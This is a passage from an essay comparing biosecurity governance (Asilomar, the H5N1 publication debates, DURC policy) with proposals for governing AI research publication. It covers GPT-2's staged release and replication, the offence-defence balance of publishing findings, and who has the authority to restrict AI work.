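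| Conferences and journals | Judge how well authors have considered consequences; set up a separate review for papers that may be too risky to publish |

The white paper separates the two tasks for conferences and journals because authors would learn to hide risks if reviewers rejected papers over the risks they disclosed. Reviewers in biology face a similar problem, since the 2026 US policy relies on scientists to make the first assessment of their own work.

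The Partnership on AI wrote that other high-stakes fields had heavily influenced its thinking, but none of its six recommendations copies a biosecurity rule. It turned to biology mainly for two ideas that it left for future work. One was an advisory body modelled on the NSABB. In its white paper, the Partnership noted that the US government created the board only after the attacks of 2001, and urged AI researchers not to wait for a comparable shock. It also had two reservations: the NSABB is a US body, so a global field would need counterparts elsewhere, and because the board reversed its advice on the H5N1 papers, nobody knows whether anyone would have followed the original recommendation.

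Fouchier and Kawaoka at first accepted the advice to redact their H5N1 papers, but redaction still failed because there was no way to vet readers. The second reservation misses this more important lesson. Yet the Partnership on AI suggests that conferences and journals handle risky papers by redacting them or by restricting code to "vetted individuals". An advisory board for AI would face the same problem unless someone first built a vetting system.

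The other idea was to sort AI research into risk levels like biosafety levels. The Partnership on AI had suggested on its project page that each level could have its own publication strategy. In the white paper it proposed six factors that might put research at a higher level:

- it makes some activity vastly easier to do at scale;
- it affects vulnerable communities or uses protected characteristics, such as race;
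- it makes a significant advance in a contentious field;
- it departs radically from the usual designs of AI systems;
- it makes it possible to impersonate people or human abilities;
- it could be used to infringe human rights or civil liberties, or to weaken institutions.

The Partnership on AI hoped that levels would make judgements of risk less subjective, but these factors would do little to help, because reviewers could easily disagree about which fields are contentious or what weakens an institution. A microbiologist assigning a biosafety level, by contrast, can start from what an organism is known to do. The white paper also reports that AI researchers did not agree on what counts as risky, whereas stem-cell journals could base their guidelines on the work of an international scientific society.

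The white paper focuses on publication and mostly leaves out research funding. By 2021, US biosecurity policy had been shifting its focus from publication to funding for almost a decade. The white paper's closest recommendation to this is to review projects earlier, but the Partnership on AI based that recommendation on review boards for human subjects and a European programme for responsible research. The recommendation would also leave the review to each laboratory's leaders, with no funder to enforce it.

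### Direct imitations

Others copied a particular event or policy from biology. The best-known example is the "Beneficial AI" conference, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, held at Asilomar in January 2017. The organisers borrowed the venue and the idea of experts meeting to set standards for their own field. The conference produced the Asilomar AI Principles, a statement that researchers and companies could sign. The NIH had soon turned the 1975 recommendations into conditions for grants, but no funder did the same for the 2017 principles. Brundage and colleagues, who cited the conference approvingly, asked what institutions could keep such statements from becoming "mere technological 'greenwash'".

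*Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020), a paper on who should decide which uses of language technology are appropriate, uses Fouchier's case as a guide to publication in that field. It covers the Dutch government's demand for an export licence, which most AI writers pass over and which is a better example of compulsion than anything the NSABB did. The paper also uses the gene-edited babies to raise the separate question of whether some research should be done at all. Its discussion of biology opens with a passage from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), in which scholars decide which discoveries to publish, swear to conceal the rest, and keep some of those even from the state.

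In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) proposed treating language models under the framework for dual-use research of concern (DURC). They trace biologists' awareness of dual use from recombinant DNA in the 1970s through the 2001 anthrax attacks and the rebuilt 1918 flu virus to H5N1, and argue that AI now faces the same dilemma. Starting this history in the 1970s is debatable, since the Asilomar organisers kept misuse off the agenda. But they recognise that "dual use" is too loose a term to regulate by, and they narrow it by considering the scope and severity of possible harm.

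To apply the DURC policy to language models, regulators would need a list of dangerous capabilities comparable to the policy's lists of effects and agents. They would also have to decide whether a model that can help with almost anything counts as "directly" misusable under the policy, a question biologists rarely had to ask about a single experiment.

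## Whether the comparison holds

Anyone who argues that AI researchers should hold work back because biologists did needs four premises:

- researchers can recognise dangerous work before they publish it;
- withholding the work keeps the capability from attackers;
- publishing it would help attackers more than defenders;
- someone has the standing and the power to decide.

Biologists never fully secured any of these, so a difficulty in AI weakens the comparison only if it is worse than what biologists faced.

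### Recognising dangerous work

US officials could write rules for dual-use biology because they could list the agents and effects they feared. AI methods are more general, so a better way to train a language model improves both the poetry and the phishing emails it writes.

Most of the obstacles to limiting access that Ovadya and Whittlestone described make dangerous research hard to recognize. They noted that harmless papers can become dangerous in combination, that progress can come in steps too small to judge, and that attackers can share researchers' goals. Dangerous combinations may be especially common in AI, because developers often adapt a model trained for one task to another.

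GPT-2 is an example of how a reviewer could underestimate the risk of publishing a paper. Some critics of OpenAI's caution said the model's text was too hard to control to be useful for disinformation. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that other researchers soon built models that could write text to fit a given headline. They advise reviewers to judge the family of methods a paper will lead to, not just the paper itself. This would catch more dangers, but a reviewer who took the advice literally might have to restrict most research on language models.

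The best reply is that some narrow areas of AI can be listed. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) describes a proposal in *Science* by Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and her co-authors. They want governments to evaluate models before release if they are trained on large amounts of biological data or on especially sensitive data. An official could apply such a rule by looking at the training data, without predicting every use of the model.

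A rule based on a list of specialised biology models would miss general-purpose models such as Claude, which learn biology along with other subjects. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026).

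Experts also disagreed about whether the work that Anthropic had blocked was dangerous. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) compares that month's warnings about AI with the older debate over gain-of-function research. One of Anthropic's five cases involved making a bird-flu virus spread more easily between mammals, which is close to what Fouchier and Kawaoka did. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, replied that many of the examples were "just basic research" with frightening names. Biologists therefore still have trouble recognising dangerous work even with a list of effects to guide them, and AI researchers have the same trouble without an agreed list.

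### Keeping the capability from attackers

A reader of Fouchier's paper who wanted to repeat the work would still need the virus, a high-containment laboratory and skilled staff. Honigsbaum likewise argues that a blueprint for a virus designed with AI is far from a weapon, because making the weapon also takes an advanced laboratory and people willing to do the experiments. These barriers are getting lower, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on biosecurity risks*. Cicero has suggested that automated laboratories, which customers could run remotely, might reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

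Model weights have much less protection of this kind. Copying them costs almost nothing, and using them takes only suitable computers. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He found that successful controls mostly act on physical things, such as uranium or cell cultures. He advised policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends heavily on controlling the spread of software or model weights.

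Attackers may not need a leak if they can rebuild the model. In 2019, when OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 but not the full one, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues announced their own version with 1.5 billion parameters in *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, as OpenAI had done, and guessed at the details OpenAI had withheld. Their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the datasets they tried. They estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing and concluded that an "overwhelming number of interested parties" could do the same.

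That conclusion goes too far. Google provided the computing, which an attacker would have had to pay for. The students also adapted their code and most of their settings from Grover, a model that a University of Washington team had built to write fake news so that they could study it. The replication is better evidence that one laboratory's restraint achieves little when others publish the method, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the defector problem. Gokaslan and Cohen made the next replication easier by releasing their dataset. By April 2023, people were downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

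Withholding can still exclude many people, because most would-be attackers have neither $50,000 nor the skill to train a model. Whom it excludes depends on what the laboratory withholds. Ovadya and Whittlestone explain that finished software helps people with almost no technical ability, while code and weights help those with some. News that a technique works may be enough for a capable group that had not thought of it. By 2019, Face2Face, a program that changes expressions in videos, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product, and Ovadya and Whittlestone thought the lack of such a product made harmful use much less likely.

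Vermeer's history of encryption supports both sides. For decades the US government restricted exports of strong encryption software. The controls very probably limited its spread, but determined users, perhaps the people the government most wanted to stop, obtained it anyway. American software companies lost business to foreign competitors. Engineers also built a weak "export-grade" option into technical standards, which left security holes that researchers were still finding in 2023.

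The protection also weakens as computing gets cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and that a model of similar ability cost about $73 to train in January 2026. The cost fell by a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model that costs $50,000 to replicate would cost less than $1,000 a little over four years later. A model that costs $100 million would still cost about $1 million after five years, so price alone would keep most people from rebuilding the largest models for a long time, though it would not stop someone who stole the weights.

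Withholding research can also reveal its importance. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard began urging colleagues not to publish on nuclear fission, and some journals agreed to hold papers back. According to *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed that the papers had stopped appearing, took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed the Soviet government to act. The publicity about GPT-2 likewise drew the attention of people interested in misuse.

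### Attackers and defenders

Even if withholding works, it is a mistake when defenders need the knowledge more than attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "offence-defence balance of knowledge" for whether publishing a finding helps those who would misuse it more than those who would guard against misuse. Their framework leaves out the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and better science, so it can be only part of the basis for a decision.

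For attackers, the first factor is counterfactual possession, the chance that they would obtain the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from other attackers. Researchers often argue that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument because every group could use it to justify publishing. They recommend asking which decision the whole field should make.

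The other factor for attackers is whether they can absorb and apply the research. They have to come across it and understand it. A paper may contain everything they need, or it may be useless without a large investment in equipment and skill. They can sometimes also learn from defensive work, for example by studying a detector to find out how to evade it.

Together these factors produce what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Publication most helps people who can use a finding but could not have made it themselves. The zone differs for each part of a release. A new scientific idea helps highly capable groups that had narrowly missed it, code helps less capable ones, and weights help people who could not afford to train the model.

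How much publication helps defenders also depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. It depends too on how many more people will work on a solution once the research is public, whether a good solution exists, and how much it costs to put in place everywhere. The greater the potential harm, the more the decision matters, whichever side publication favours.

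The table applies these questions to three cases. Shevlane and Dafoe analyse software flaws in some detail, but they discuss pathogens only in general terms and do not work through GPT-2's weights. The entries marked † therefore apply their framework to what happened with H5N1 and GPT-2, and are not their own judgements.

| Question | A software flaw | The H5N1 results | GPT-2's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
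| Would attackers get it anyway? | Probably, since flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Unlikely, except for expert laboratories † | Yes, with some skill and about $50,000 † |
| What else would they need? | Sometimes almost nothing, if code that exploits the flaw is public | The virus, a high-containment laboratory and skilled staff † | A suitable computer and a way to spread the text † |
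| What can defenders do with it? | Write a patch, often within weeks | Look for the same mutations in birds and patients, and start on vaccines sooner † | Build detectors, though attackers can learn to evade them |
| How easily does a solution spread? | Easily, often through automatic updates | Slowly, because vaccines take time to make and deliver † | Slowly, because people would have to change what they trust |
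| Whom does publication favour? | Usually defenders, once the software's maker has had time to write a patch | Uncertain, with very high stakes † | Attackers slightly, and less as copies appear † |

Whether publishing the H5N1 mutations was justified depends mostly on how much they help surveillance and vaccine work. Publication could enable few new attackers, because anyone equipped to repeat the work was close to being able to devise it, but a single success could have been catastrophic. In February 2019, many people could have misused GPT-2 but not built an equivalent. By November, fewer people depended on OpenAI's release for that capability, because other groups had released larger models. On this reasoning, OpenAI had a fair case for a short delay and little to gain from a longer one.

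AI researchers were slow to make comparisons like this, and in the GPT-2 debate they borrowed both concepts and conclusions from computer security. The Grover team argued that attackers would build their own models anyway, that defenders learn from studying an attack, and that secrecy does not make anyone safer. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected to OpenAI's delay because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous and said this was a reason for openness, as in information security. Gokaslan told Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers often withhold details of software flaws for only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for taking several months.

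These arguments work for software because engineers can patch it, but AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a gang that used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. The gang exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which people have good reason to keep. Detection also helps less than its supporters hoped. When the Grover team filtered out the fake articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them.

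Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their evidence is mostly about fake text and voices, so the conclusion may not extend to all of AI. The reasoning from computer security still applies to an AI tool that finds software flaws, because defenders can patch them. Biology is a better guide when defenders have no quick fix. For example, if a tool helps to design viruses, they face the same slow work on vaccines as they did with H5N1.

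### Who decides

The NIH could enforce the Asilomar recommendations because it funded most of the research, and journals could at least delay a paper. AI companies fund their own research and can publish it on their own websites or on preprint servers. *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* (Quartz) identifies this as a key difference between genetics in 1975 and AI in 2023.

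In 2008 Berg said, though not about AI, that scientists from publicly funded institutions should work with the public on regulation as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, use his warning to criticise the Asilomar AI Principles. They object that people with a financial interest in AI coordinated the 2017 conference, that only invited guests could shape its agenda, and that prominent critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, were absent. They also find the 23 principles vague. One, for example, calls for a "healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers without explaining what would make it healthy.

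Blue and Hogan overstate the contrast with 1975, because Stanford had already applied to patent the technique under discussion. But biologists came to share their main concern. At a meeting marking the conference's twenty-fifth anniversary, scientists, lawyers and ethicists agreed that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

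Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, a 2021 project for the Center on Long-Term Risk, looked for cases in which private actors had restrained a technology with little help from government. From about 20 leads he chose six that resembled AI, and judged Asilomar and Szilard's campaign the most successful. He found five conditions that seemed to make such efforts more likely:

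- **The risk is prominent.** AI now meets this condition, since the heads of leading companies warn about it publicly.
- **Government looks ready to step in.** A wish to avoid outside regulation helped to motivate the Asilomar organisers.
- **The field is small.** AI research as a whole is not, but Loke notes that the groups trying to build the most general systems may be few enough to cooperate.
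- **Gatekeepers support it.** Journals and conferences can help, but they have no hold over a company that does not need them.
- **Respected scientists support it.** Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI.

Loke spent only an hour or two on each lead, rated them subjectively and drew several of his cases from biotechnology, so his list is a set of plausible guesses. He also observed that governments usually take over the rules later, as the NIH did after Asilomar.

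One attempt at self-restraint in AI has failed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Vermeer writes that AI developers, including many who had signed the letter, promptly ignored it. He attributes the success of the 1974 moratorium to a small community that agreed on the risks and kept to narrow technical questions, but AI researchers do not agree on the risks of their field.

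Vermeer concludes that the right model depends on how AI develops. If dangerous systems need scarce resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, he favours the model of nuclear controls. If AI poses little risk, he would leave it mostly to private standards bodies, as with the internet. If dangerous systems are cheap to build, he favours the model of genetic engineering, in which trusted public institutions help researchers agree on rules. The genetic engineering model is weak against deliberate misuse. Vermeer classes genetic engineering as not dual-use, based on policy at the time of Asilomar, when the organisers had excluded weapons from the discussion.

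A company that decides for itself what to withhold can also use safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy, as Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018. According to Quartz, OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and safety implications" when it declined to describe how it had trained GPT-4. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. Outside review would answer this objection, because reviewers could examine the withheld material in confidence and say whether the danger justified withholding it. Cicero and her co-authors want governments to do something similar with biological models, arguing that developers' promises to test their own models are important but "cannot stand alone".

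After Asilomar, Cambridge, Massachusetts, set a precedent for outside review. In 1976 the city threatened to ban recombinant DNA research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology unless a local review board could agree on rules. The board met in public twice a week that autumn and questioned the scientists, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The city's ordinance of February 1977 went further than the NIH guidelines by requiring regular inspections, and Cambridge still became a centre of the biotechnology industry. The city could threaten a ban because the laboratories were within its limits. An AI model that people use over the internet would need a national or international reviewer.

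Such a reviewer could also abuse its position. After the Second World War, US officials used the secrecy rules for nuclear research to silence critics and denied information to the critics' lawyers.

Anthropic's disclosure of September 2026 drew objections to a private company's power to decide what to block. Two critics feared that a company might block too little. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, objected that the company had acted voluntarily, with no legal guardrails behind it, and US Representative Greg Casar said that "we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model* (2026). Honigsbaum reports that Andersen worried instead about a company blocking too much, since it can judge a line of research dangerous and "just shut it down".

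Angela Rasmussen, another virologist, accused AI companies of promoting imaginary bioweapons to escape scrutiny of their products. Honigsbaum also reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI were calling for regulation that week, which is difficult to reconcile with her accusation. A month later, in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, Rasmussen (2026) used the comparison to criticize the AI industry. She mocked the idea that virologists cannot regulate themselves and pointed out that institutions, local and federal governments, and sometimes international bodies already regulate their work.

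She is right that virologists work under more layers of oversight, but in the United States much of that oversight applies only to publicly funded research, so it did not cover the horsepox project. Most leading AI research is in the same position, because the companies doing it do not depend on grants that a government could withdraw.
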